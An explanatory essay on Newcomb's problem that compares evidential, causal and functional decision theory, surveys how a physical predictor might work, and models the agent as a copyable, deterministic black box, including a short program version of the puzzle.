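# The agent as a copyable, deterministic black box in Newcomb's problem

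## Newcomb's problem and the assumptions about the agent

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between options. The agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing, or leaves that box empty if it expects two-boxing. The agent knows these rules and that the predictor is usually right, but does not know the forecast.

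| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a Californian physicist, devised the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), it reached the philosopher Robert Nozick at a cocktail party, through a mutual friend at Princeton. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and published an article on it in 1969. The details have since changed slightly. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) notes that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's version and that the agent had "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Later writers often put a number on that confidence, commonly 90%.

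People disagree about the answer, usually with some conviction. In 1974 Martin Gardner gave his *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick, who had read the letters responding to an earlier column. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing. Five recommended cheating, and the other 17 thought that the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, or that no such predictor could exist. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards two-boxing. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% chose it and 31.2% chose one-boxing.

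The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists conditions that usually go unstated. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since any earlier thinking might influence the forecast. The agent plays once, cares only about the money, and values each extra dollar as much as the last. Neal defines the predictor's accuracy, R, as the probability that the prediction is correct, and assumes it is the same for agents who one-box and agents who two-box. A single overall success rate would not be enough, because if 85% of people two-box, a predictor with no skill can be right 85% of the time by forecasting two-boxing for everybody.

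### The two standard calculations

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that we should judge an act by its expected payoff, weighting each possible payoff by its probability given that the agent does the act. The agent finds the million with probability R if they one-box and 1 − R if they two-box, since a two-boxer finds it only when the predictor has made a mistake.

EDT value of one-boxing = R × 1,000,000

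EDT value of two-boxing = R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

With R = 0.9 these come to $900,000 and $101,000, so EDT favours one-boxing. The two values are equal at R = 0.5005, and one-boxing has the higher value at any accuracy above that. The threshold is close to 0.5 because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. If it were ten times as large, the threshold would be 0.55.

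Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by its expected effects. Leaving the transparent box behind does not cause money to appear in the opaque one, whose contents are already fixed. So the agent should evaluate both acts using the same probability, q, that the predictor forecast one-boxing.

CDT value of one-boxing = q × 1,000,000

CDT value of two-boxing = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

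Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000 whatever q is, and the comparison doesn't involve R. The payoff table gives the same result without probabilities because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column, which decision theorists call dominance.

In Gardner's column, Nozick used a parallel case to explain why an agent should ignore the known correlation between act and prediction. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene responsible also produces a leaning towards scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to one in professional baseball, but he chooses baseball because choosing the academic career would be evidence that he has the gene, which he would much rather not have. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since no choice of career can change who the man's father was. He also admitted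 that a clear case does not settle an unclear one by itself. Anyone who offers the parallel must explain why Newcomb's problem seems so much harder.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the dispute as one between efficacious acts and merely auspicious ones, which are signs of a good outcome but don't help bring it about. One-boxers reply that they end up richer. Defenders of CDT generally accept this, but answer that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality.

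The EDT calculation can use R, which describes the predictor's record with agents in general, only if the agent knows nothing else that bears on whether this particular prediction is correct. Neal illustrates this with a story by other writers about a game-show contestant who is a graduate student in philosophy. The predictor asked her only whether she studied philosophy. She knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. EDT and CDT then agree that she should take both, however good the predictor's record is.

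Opinions differ on how high the predictor's accuracy, R, must be to create a real dilemma. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if R were only 0.6. Neal thinks that many people would still take one, and sees no need for near-perfect accuracy, since the two theories conflict as soon as R exceeds 0.5005.

### Four assumptions about the agent

None of this requires an account of how the predictor works, and the usual statement of the problem does not give one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version states only that the prediction is reliable. In Gardner's column, Nozick invited readers to imagine either God or a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, uses a superintelligence called Omega that has been right on all 100 occasions observed so far. Readers who picture God may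 well differ from those who picture the graduate student on how the choice is connected to the contents of the box.

Many treatments fill the gap with assumptions about the agent. They take the agent to be non-magical, a black box, copyable and deterministic.

A **non-magical** predictor works through ordinary physical causes. The visiting graduate student, for example, measures a brain, applies a theory of human psychology and fills the box accordingly, so the earlier state of the brain helps explain both the forecast and the later choice. The assumption would be false if the predictor looked into the future and saw the choice directly, or if the choice were independent of the agent's physical state, so that no measurement of the brain could reveal it. Neal excludes the first possibility by requiring the predictor to be part of the physical world.

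A **black box** is a system described only by the output it gives for each input. Most people treat a vending machine this way, since they know which button produces which snack and don't care about the mechanism. In Newcomb's problem, the assumption is that only the agent's choice matters. Omega fits this assumption because it fills the opaque box for anyone it expects to one-box, whatever their reasoning. To illustrate a case where the assumption fails, Yudkowsky imagines a being that rewards only people who list their options in English and pick the last in alphabetical order. Someone who made the same choice for a different reason would get nothing. Yudkowsky uses the contrast to reject the charge that Omega rewards irrationality, since an agent can adopt any method of reasoning that leads to one-boxing.

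An agent is **copyable** if someone can make a second system that would choose as the first does in the same situation. A spreadsheet is copyable, since a duplicate file gives the same totals for the same entries. A person would not be copyable if their choice depended on a detail of the brain that could not be recorded without destroying it. The assumption requires only that copying be possible in principle, however difficult it would be to copy a human being in practice.

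A **deterministic** agent always makes the same choice from the same internal state and the same input. A pocket calculator, for example, always gives 56 for seven times eight. An agent who one-boxes only if a Geiger counter clicks in the next second is not deterministic, at least if radioactive decay is as random as physicists generally believe.

In an online discussion of decision theory, one participant combined all four assumptions by proposing an agent that models itself as a copyable, deterministic process that it cannot simulate. The agent knows that the matter inside its head obeys known physical laws. It cannot run itself in advance to see what it will decide, but it can reason about what each decision would imply. The participant's example was a finite machine made of cogs, levers and punched tape. Some of the machine's possible starting states lead it to one choice, and the rest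 lead it to the other.

Suppose that a predictor has copied the machine before it chooses and has watched what the copy does. If the machine takes one box, it must have begun in a one-boxing state. The copy began in the same state and also took one box, so the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. Likewise, if the machine takes both boxes, then so did the copy, and the opaque box is empty. The machine therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. This reasoning infers the past from the choice without assuming that the choice can change the past.

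The participant first applied the idea to a prisoner's dilemma between copies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The participant held that the copy version is well specified and the version with a "predictor" is not, and complained that people tend to replace the predictor with something like God. Whether the original puzzle is underspecified is a larger question, but specifying the mechanism does not resolve the disagreement between the two theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who think alike and know it, and concludes that each should defect. One twin's cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate, but does not cause it. A defender of CDT can accept every step of the cog machine's reasoning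 about its starting state and still deny that that reasoning is the right way to compare its options.

### Prediction without all four assumptions

Some of these assumptions can hold without the others. A clockwork agent could be deterministic but impossible to copy, if nobody could read its settings without breaking it. A gambling machine could be duplicated exactly without being deterministic, though the duplicate would share its odds but not the result of each play. A being that rewards agents for reasoning alphabetically does not treat them as black boxes, even if they are physical, copyable and deterministic.

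Determinism is neither necessary nor sufficient for predictability. Nozick pointed out in Gardner's column that scientific laws might fix every event and still not be recursive, so that no step-by-step computation could work out what they imply. A predictor who could see ahead in time might forecast an undetermined choice without needing a copy of the agent, but this would violate the requirement that the set-up be non-magical.

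A predictor can also do fairly well by ordinary means, without copying anyone. Neal describes one that sorts people into categories and knows how often each category one-boxes. In his simplest example, 80% of the population belongs to a group in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belongs to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor forecasts each group's majority choice, it is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make the two rates equal, it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a randomly selected 13.9% of the larger one, which gives an accuracy of R = 0.77 for both kinds of agent. EDT then values one-boxing at $770,000 and two-boxing at $231,000, while CDT still favours two-boxing by $1,000.

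This predictor knows only which group each person belongs to. Whether those people are deterministic doesn't affect the arithmetic.

The figures in that example are invented, but there is some experimental evidence that such prediction is possible. Neal discusses a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who gave 40 people a series of prisoner's dilemmas and then a small-stakes Newcomb problem. They told the participants that a computer program had predicted their final choice from their earlier answers, though no such program existed. Of the participants, 65% one-boxed. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have been right for 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. Neal cautions that these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because they chose and tested it on the same 40 people. Still, the rule could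 be considerably less accurate and remain accurate enough for EDT and CDT to conflict.

Near-perfect accuracy is much harder to explain this way. Neal argues that only a predictor who simulates the agent's thoughts could achieve it. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson goes further and counts anything that can reliably predict an agent's behaviour as a copy of that agent. One of his readers objected that forecasting the choice of boxes might require predicting only a small part of the brain.

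## Ruling out magic: how a physical predictor could know the choice

Requiring a non-magical set-up rules out several ways of connecting the agent's choice to the money. Most of them would make one-boxing correct even under CDT, so the two theories would recommend the same choice.

### What the requirement excludes

Suppose the predictor has a time machine. The predictor waits until the agent has chosen, then travels back to the previous day and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty accordingly. The choice now causes the predictor's knowledge, and that knowledge causes the money to be there or not. CDT can no longer assign the same probability to the box being full for both acts. It must weight the payoffs by R, the probability that the predictor reads the choice correctly, which gives the same values as EDT in the standard problem. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing on causal grounds,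 unless the predictor is barely better than chance. Leslie (1991) makes the general point that there would be no paradox if people knew that one-boxing caused the earlier prediction. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, extend this point to a predictor who perceives the future choice directly or hears about it from future witnesses. They add that the two theories would still recommend one-boxing for different reasons, since EDT's recommendation doesn't depend on what causes what.

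Information from the future does not always have this effect. Bourne and Caddick Bourne discuss a story in which an agent travels back to an archaeological dig where finders keep what they unearth. A probably accurate newspaper from the following day reports that someone with one thumb found a statue that the agent badly wants. Everyone at the dig appears to have two thumbs, and the agent is carrying hedge clippers. Nikk Effingham argues that in such cases finding the statue depends causally on cutting off a thumb, so even CDT recommends doing so. Bourne and Caddick Bourne think a defender of CDT can reasonably reject this, because cutting off the thumb might help cause the newspaper report, but the report does not put the statue in the ground. In the time-machine version of Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the information from the future determines where the money goes.

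Making God the predictor raises the older problem of divine foreknowledge and human freedom, which Craig uses Newcomb's paradox to illustrate in non-theological terms. What the agent should do may depend on how God knows the choice. If God's knowledge comes from the future choice itself, the case resembles the time machine case. If God instead predicts the choice from the agent's present character, the choice has no effect on what is in the box, and the usual dispute over what to choose remains.

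The predictor might also cheat, for example with a hidden trapdoor that empties the opaque box whenever the agent reaches for the transparent one. Taking both boxes would then cause the agent to lose the million, so everyone should one-box.

On the agent's side, the requirement excludes a choice that is independent of the agent's physical state. If nothing the predictor could measure or look up were correlated with the choice, a predictor limited to physical evidence could do no better than R = 0.5. EDT would then value one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000, and so agree with CDT. But the choice need not be entirely physical. If an immaterial soul had steady habits, they would show in the agent's past behaviour, and a predictor could use them.

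Neal points out that Nozick's 1969 article explicitly set aside influence backwards in time. This stipulation does not depend on such influence being impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Backward Causation* cites an argument that the known structure of reality does not rule it out.

### Mackie's survey of explanations

Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, doubts that any explanation of the predictor's success could fit the whole story. Mackie calls the predictor the seer and the agent the player. The table lists the main explanations Mackie surveys and the part of the usual story that each one gives up.

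| How the seer succeeds | Reasonable choice | What the explanation gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A trapdoor removes the money if the player takes both boxes | One box | Contents fixed before the choice |
| The choice affects the past | One box | Contents unaffected by the choice |
| The seer learns from earlier rounds with the same player | One box | A single round of play |
| The seer hypnotises the player into making the predicted choice | Both boxes, if the player could | A free choice |
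| The seer's infallible psychology reads a fixed character | Neither, since advice can't alter the choice | A free choice |
| The seer has been lucky, or uses methods that this player can escape | Both boxes | A record that applies to this player |

If the seer can be fooled, Mackie thinks the best character to have is a deceptive one. The player should seem to be a one-boxer, and perhaps even intend at first to take one box, but then take both at the last minute. He concludes that no conceivable situation satisfies everything in the natural reading of the story, and that the paradoxical situation "simply cannot occur".

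The row about infallible psychology matters a great deal because it is closest to what most people imagine. Mackie called the question of what to do "idle" if the player's earlier character determines the answer, but, as Neal notes, he softened this claim for cases where character does not rigidly determine the choice. His argument may therefore not apply to a fallible psychologist. Someone who always buys the cheaper of two identical kettles is easy to predict, but still decides by comparing the prices.

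Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, tried to refute Mackie's verdict with a physically detailed story. It takes place in a classical, deterministic world where the predictors are "dwarfs" far smaller than the particles in a human body. The dwarfs measure those particles precisely enough to predict human behaviour for the next 24 hours, much as astronomers predict the motion of planets. Almost a day before the agent decides, they put a microscopic cheque for either nothing or £1,000,000 in the second box. They can affect human-sized objects only slowly, so they could not reveal the amount in time.

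Nothing travels into the past in this story, but Schmidt maintains that the choice influences the cheque. In another version, tiny robots kill a dwarf if they predict that the agent will take the visible £1,000, and Schmidt expects a court would convict a greedy agent of causing the death. One objection is that the earlier state of the agent's particles causes both the prediction and the choice. Schmidt replies that in a deterministic world any two events have some earlier state of the universe as a common cause, so by that reasoning nothing would ever cause anything else.

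This reply is inadequate because a struck match is part of the causal chain that leads to a fire, but the decision is not part of the chain that leads from the agent's particles to the dwarfs' instruments and on to the cheque. Schmidt accepts that there is no backward causation in some senses of the word, and Neal finds none in the ordinary sense. The dwarfs are better understood as an extremely accurate physical predictor, which leaves EDT and CDT in conflict.

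### Slezak's defence of the demon

Peter Slezak, by contrast, thinks the search for a mechanism is a mistake. In *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (2005), he argues that the demon's supernatural powers generate the puzzle, so anyone who explains them away is no longer discussing the same problem. McKay had suggested that an agent who saw the demon's impressive record might come to suspect cleverly arranged cheating. Slezak replies that McKay has no right to change the story so that the puzzle disappears, and that someone who came across one of Escher's impossible staircases in real life would also look for the trick.

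Slezak mainly argues against the view that the agent's brain state at the time of a scan causes both the prediction and the later choice. Slezak argues that if this state comes before the prediction, the eventual decision might depart from it, and the agent is in effect hoping to outwit the demon. If the state is the decision itself, it comes after the prediction and could cause it only backwards in time. But the first possibility is fairly harmless, because a gap between scan and decision makes room for mistakes, and in Slezak's own statement of the problem the demon is wrong 5% of the time.

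Slezak compares the problem to the Liar paradox ("This sentence is false") instead of proposing a mechanism for the prediction. The demon predicts whatever the agent chooses, and the agent chooses the opposite of whatever the demon predicts, so the agent chooses the opposite of whatever they choose, which is impossible. Slezak concludes that the idea of a right choice here is misconceived.

The contradiction depends on an agent who sets out to defy the prediction, which Newcomb's problem doesn't require. A two-boxer takes both boxes whatever the demon has predicted, and usually the demon has predicted just that. *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess 2012) also defends the problem's legitimacy against Slezak and others.

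Slezak also describes a laboratory version. Electrodes on the scalp pick up brain activity that begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding, and a computer uses the signal to fill or empty the box in that interval. Neal objects that this leaves no time to deliberate after the box has been filled. The laboratory version is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Slezak's argument, because if it presents the same choice as the original puzzle, as Slezak says, the puzzle doesn't need supernatural powers.

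### A predictor with no fantastic element

Another sceptic, José Luis Bermúdez, ended an essay on Newcomb's problem by challenging anyone who takes the problem seriously to describe a case in full and explain how a rational agent could come to have the probabilities it requires. Neal's August 2026 paper responds by developing the predictor that sorts people into categories.

The predictor needs to know each group's share of the population, w, and the fraction of the group that one-boxes, f. It then chooses a probability, p, of forecasting one-boxing for members of that group. Its accuracy for each kind of agent is as follows, with the sums running over all the groups:

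Accuracy for one-boxers = sum of (p × f × w) ÷ sum of (f × w)

Accuracy for two-boxers = sum of ((1 − p) × (1 − f) × w) ÷ sum of ((1 − f) × w)

The predictor sets the values of p so that both results equal R. One of Neal's cases has three groups, shown here for a population of 1,000.

| Group | People | One-boxers | Two-boxers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 160 | 40 | One-boxing for everyone |
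| B | 300 | 30 | 270 | Two-boxing for everyone |
| C | 500 | 350 | 150 | One-boxing for a random 63.3% |

If the predictor forecast each group's majority choice, it would correctly predict 94% of the one-boxers but only 59% of the two-boxers. Randomising in group C evens out the two rates at 70.7%. On average, the predictor then correctly predicts about 382 of the 540 one-boxers (all those in A and 63.3% of those in C) and about 325 of the 460 two-boxers (all those in B and 36.7% of those in C). EDT values one-boxing at $707,000 and two-boxing at $294,000, so it favours one-boxing by a wide margin, in conflict with CDT.

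Accuracy can be higher if the one-boxers are concentrated in one group. In another of Neal's cases, a tenth of the population belongs to a group in which 40% one-box, and nobody outside it does. The predictor forecasts two-boxing for all outsiders and one-boxing for 94.1% of the group. It is right about 94.1% of one-boxers and the same share of two-boxers, even though most of the group takes both boxes.

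To get the figures for f, the predictor has to deceive a sample of people into thinking they face a genuine Newcomb problem, because their answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with real money. It has no record of accuracy yet, so it fakes one, perhaps by bribing people to pose as satisfied past participants. If the sample's choices show that it can't achieve the accuracy it advertised, it tries again with a lower figure and new people. Neal admits that this search might fail. People who hear that R is 0.7 might behave in a way that allows only 0.65, people who hear 0.65 might allow only 0.6, and so on down to 0.5. Neal thinks this unlikely, since there is little reason for people to become less predictable as the advertised accuracy falls.

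This predictor copies nobody and doesn't need deterministic agents. If every member of group C decided by a private lottery with a 70% chance of one-boxing, and no earlier fact settled the result, the expected accuracy would still be 70.7%. The method's accuracy is limited by how strongly each group favors one choice.

### What the agent may know

A predictor can be accurate overall and still fail to create a Newcomb problem for a particular agent, as with the philosophy student who could work out that her box was empty. Someone who has seen the table above and knows they are in group B is in the same position. A member of group C with the same knowledge thinks there is a 63.3% chance that the opaque box contains the million, whichever choice they make. Their choice is therefore no further evidence about what the box contains, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

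An agent who does not know their own group can safely know everything else in the table. One-boxing is then evidence about which group they belong to. Of the 540 one-boxers, 30% are in A, 6% in B and 65% in C, so a one-boxer should expect to find the million with probability 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.633, or 0.707 using unrounded figures. The same reasoning gives a two-boxer a probability of 0.293. Agents would probably know their group if it depended on age or height, but might easily not know it if it depended on brain volume or gene variants.

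Agents may also know their own group, provided that they have little idea how people in the various groups choose. Their own choice is then evidence of how others in their group choose, and so of the prediction. If the groups are equal in size and the agent has no prior reason to distinguish between them, the probability that the prediction is correct is exactly R. Otherwise it differs from R. For example, if R = 0.7, two groups contain 80% and 20% of the population, and every one-boxing rate is equally likely beforehand, the probability is about 0.72 for a member of the larger group and 0.63 for a member of the smaller one.

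The greatest threat to an agent's trust in the predictor is private knowledge, such as an unusual religious upbringing or an argument for two-boxing that seems too original for the predictor to have anticipated. Neal models this with a trait that the predictor ignores. Again with R = 0.7, an agent who shares the trait with 40% of people should put the chance of a correct prediction at about 0.66, and one who shares it with 20% should put it at 0.56. Both figures are still above 0.5005, the threshold above which EDT and CDT recommend different choices, but an agent who felt truly exceptional might give a lower estimate. Neal accepts that only experience could show whether a real set-up would work, but argues that being able to imagine one in ordinary terms is enough.

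### The impersonal problem and the case for two-boxing

Neal believes two-boxing is right in all these cases. To make this easier to see, Neal introduces an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. If most of the population would one-box, the predictor puts the million in every opaque box. Otherwise it leaves them all empty. The agent knows only that the proportion of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R.

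Take R = 0.8, and suppose that the agent initially thinks the two proportions equally likely and considers themselves typical. They would then one-box with probability 0.8 in the first population and 0.2 in the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability that most people one-box, given that this agent does, is:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000, as it would in a standard Newcomb problem with an equally accurate predictor. CDT recommends taking both boxes, as usual.

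One-boxers like to ask two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?" This objection fails in the impersonal problem because everyone in the population finds the same thing in the opaque box, so every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer. A defender of EDT could instead compare many populations, half of each type, where 80% of one-boxers would find the million and only 20% of two-boxers would. But most of those one-boxers would be rich because they lived among other one-boxers, and taking one box does not move anybody to a different population.

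Neal compares this with the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer. Almost everyone agrees that a person in this case who enjoys smoking should smoke. Defenders of EDT usually justify this by appealing to the "tickle", the craving that the lesion produces. They argue that someone who notices the craving already has evidence that they have the lesion, and smoking adds no more. Critics object that people don't always know their own desires. *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) reports Bermúdez's answer that an agent must know their own preferences to work out what each theory recommends, and so to face the dilemma at all.

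Neal changes the story to remove the tickle. Everybody wants to smoke and knows the facts, and the lesion works by inclining people towards a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. Since everybody has the craving, it is no longer evidence of the lesion, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks that smoking is still the sensible choice, since abstaining would not remove the lesion. Similarly, an agent's choice in Newcomb's problem would not change whatever mixture of genes, education and reading explains why the agent resembles the people whose choices the predictor studied. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, considers such a lesion absurd. He argues that any realistic lesion would also cause smoking among people who had never heard of its link with cancer, and that CDT and EDT give those people the same advice. Neal replies that it is easy enough to imagine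 a population in which everyone has heard of the link.

The sharpest disagreement concerns a story by the philosopher John Pollock, in which the predictor relies on a gene with a one-boxing variant and a two-boxing variant. An agent who took a genetic test would know what was in the opaque box, and would take both boxes whatever the result. Pollock concludes, and Neal agrees, that the agent should skip the $500 test and take both boxes.

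Neal quotes Ahmed's reply that the agent faces different problems before and after the test. The choice is a sign of what is in the box only before the test, so there is nothing wrong with choosing differently afterwards. Insisting that the sign makes no practical difference without a causal connection assumes that EDT is false.

This blocks Pollock's inference. Even if two-boxing is better given each test result, it follows that two-boxing is better without the test only if both acts should be judged using the same probabilities for the two results, which EDT denies. *Two-boxing is irrational* goes further and argues that agents who expect to two-box have no intelligible aim that justifies it, since they can only say that they will get more than they would have got by one-boxing. Defenders of CDT would answer that this is a good aim.

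Neal describes the judgements about lesions as intuitive, and a reader with different intuitions can resist them. But defenders of EDT who reply this way must then make the uncomfortable recommendation of one-boxing to an agent who knows that a friend looking into the open back of the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever the friend saw. They cannot excuse this by saying the scenario is too strange to judge, because the predictor relies only on ordinary statistics.

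## The agent as a black box that turns situations into choices

A predictor that is nearly always right must know more about each agent than Neal's does, but it needs the agent's reasons, mood and views on decision theory only as clues to what the agent will choose.

The black-box assumption replaces the agent with its policy, the rule that assigns a choice to every situation the agent could observe. In the standard problem, the agent always sees the same thing, a closed box next to $1,000, so a deterministic agent has only two possible policies: take only the closed box, or take the $1,000 as well.

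Policies are more informative when the agent could see different things. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) discuss a version by Gary Drescher in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. A policy now has to specify one choice for when the large box is full and another for when it is empty. If the predictor is never wrong, the four possible policies pay as follows.

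| Choice on seeing the million | Choice on seeing the large box empty | What the agent finds | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both | One box | Empty | $0 |
| Both | Both | Empty | $1,000 |

Agents with either of the last two policies find the large box empty because of what they would have done if it had been full. A record of their actual behaviour would not include that hypothetical choice.

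Yudkowsky and Soares use the case to defend functional decision theory (FDT), the view that an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed. FDT relies more on the black-box assumption than EDT or CDT does, so FDT's critics have done the most to test that assumption.

### Newcomb's problem as a short program

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a writer using the name cousin_it turned Newcomb's problem into a computer program. One function, `agent()`, returns a choice. Another, `world()`, works out the payoff. The program can be written like this:

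```
def world():
    prediction = agent()
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == "one box" else 0
    choice = agent()
    return opaque if choice == "one box" else opaque + 1000
```

The program calls the agent's function once to fill the box and again to let the agent choose.

| Step | Function that returns "one box" | Function that returns "both" |
|---|---|---|
| First call | "one box" | "both" |
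| Contents of the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Second call | "one box" | "both" |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The other two payoffs in the usual table, $0 and $1,001,000, never occur, because they would require the two calls to return different answers. How the function reaches its answer doesn't affect the payoff. A single line that returns "one box" leads to the same payoff as a long program that returns "one box" after evaluating the arguments published since 1969.

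As cousin_it points out, one can prove what each answer leads to without looking at the agent's code. A commenter on the post suggested the simpler method of replacing every call to `agent()` with a fixed answer, running the program, and repeating this with the other answer. This gives $1,000,000 for "one box" and $1,000 for "both".

A defender of CDT can reply that by the time the agent deliberates, the first call is over and the box is either full or empty, so only the second call is still open. If we replace only the second call and leave `prediction` as it is, "both" pays $1,000 more, as in the standard CDT calculation. The two calls in the program must agree, but that doesn't settle which of them an agent should imagine changing when it considers the option it won't take. The program also leaves out the possibility that the agent is unsure which of the two calls it is.

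### What the program takes for granted

The program is a good model of Newcomb's problem only if the payoff depends on the agent's answer and not on its reasoning, the agent receives the same input on both calls, and the agent affects the outcome only through its answer.

In the program above, `agent()` takes no input, so the agent can't tell the calls apart. Suppose instead that the predictor tests a copy of the agent in a room with white walls, and the real agent chooses in a room with blue walls. An agent that one-boxes in white rooms and two-boxes in blue ones would leave with $1,001,000. The agent is deterministic and the predictor ran the right program, but the prediction fails because the copy faced a different situation from the real agent.

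William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case in which the input matters a great deal. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but a long-dead predictor put a bomb in it if they predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor simulated the agent and is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent sees a bomb in Left and a note saying that the prediction was Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left and burning to death, which he considers plainly wrong.

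A commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, it would have taken Left, so a real agent who sees a bomb must be facing one of the predictor's rare mistakes. The real agent can then safely take Right, because its response to seeing a bomb played no part in the prediction. But if the simulated agent saw a bomb too, the same entry in the policy determines both the simulated choice and the real one. A policy of taking Left would then save $100 almost every time, at a tiny risk of death. MacAskill's objection has force only in this version, where the dispute is over whether to judge the policy in advance or the act at the time.

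An agent may also affect the world in ways other than through its answer. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) mentions an agent that might overheat in an environment where some actions need more computation than others. The paper raises this as a difficulty for CDT, but it affects any description of an agent by its choices alone. Two programs could give the same answer in every situation even though only one damages the machine it runs on.

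Influences can also pass from the surroundings into the agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs through repeated variation and selection, to produce an oscillating circuit. The resulting design used the circuit tracks on the motherboard as a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation of the circuit board alone would have left out those signals. Similarly, a predictor could get an agent's choice wrong by leaving something that affects it out of the simulation.

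### Decision-determined problems and fairness

Yudkowsky calls a problem decision-determined if its payoffs depend only on what the agent decides, or would decide, and not on how it reaches the decision. The program above qualifies because `world()` uses only the agent's answers.

Yudkowsky and Soares use this distinction to answer the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They accept that a problem is unfair if it rewards agents for their method of choosing, as in Yudkowsky's example of a being that pays only agents who choose alphabetically. But they deny that Newcomb's problem does this.

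A small change to the program makes it unfair in this sense. Suppose `world()` inspects the agent's code instead of calling `agent()`, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the code ranks options according to EDT. One agent takes one box because of an EDT calculation, and another because it promised to. Both receive $1,000,000 in the original program, but in the altered one the second agent's box is empty, and would have been empty whatever it chose.

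Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents control what they choose but not which decision procedure they use. They conclude that it is fair to reward agents for a predicted choice but not for their procedure. A deterministic agent's procedure also fixes its choice, which makes this distinction less clear. But many different procedures lead to one-boxing, and Newcomb's predictor rewards all of them.

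They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. The restriction to the problem at hand excludes cases such as a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to everyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. This mind reader needs to know only each agent's policy, so treating agents as black boxes doesn't guarantee fairness.

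Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. They imagine a game that punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows FDT. A program for this game would compare the output of `agent()` with the output of `fiona()` and use nothing else from the player, so the game looks decision-determined. Yet Fiona always loses, though agents who follow other theories might win. They suggest comparing her result with that of Carl, who follows CDT, in a game built around a copy of Carl. But they know of no general way to convert a game that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent game that is unfair to another.

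Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks what it means for an outcome to "depend" only on the agent's behaviour. If an outcome depends on whatever is evidence for it, EDT will often do better than FDT. If dependence means that the outcome would change if the agent acted differently, defenders of CDT can reply that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends partly on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz concludes that there is no independent standard of fairness by which FDT always wins. MacAskill also thinks it is a weak argument to say that FDT does best in fair problems without being able to define a fair problem.

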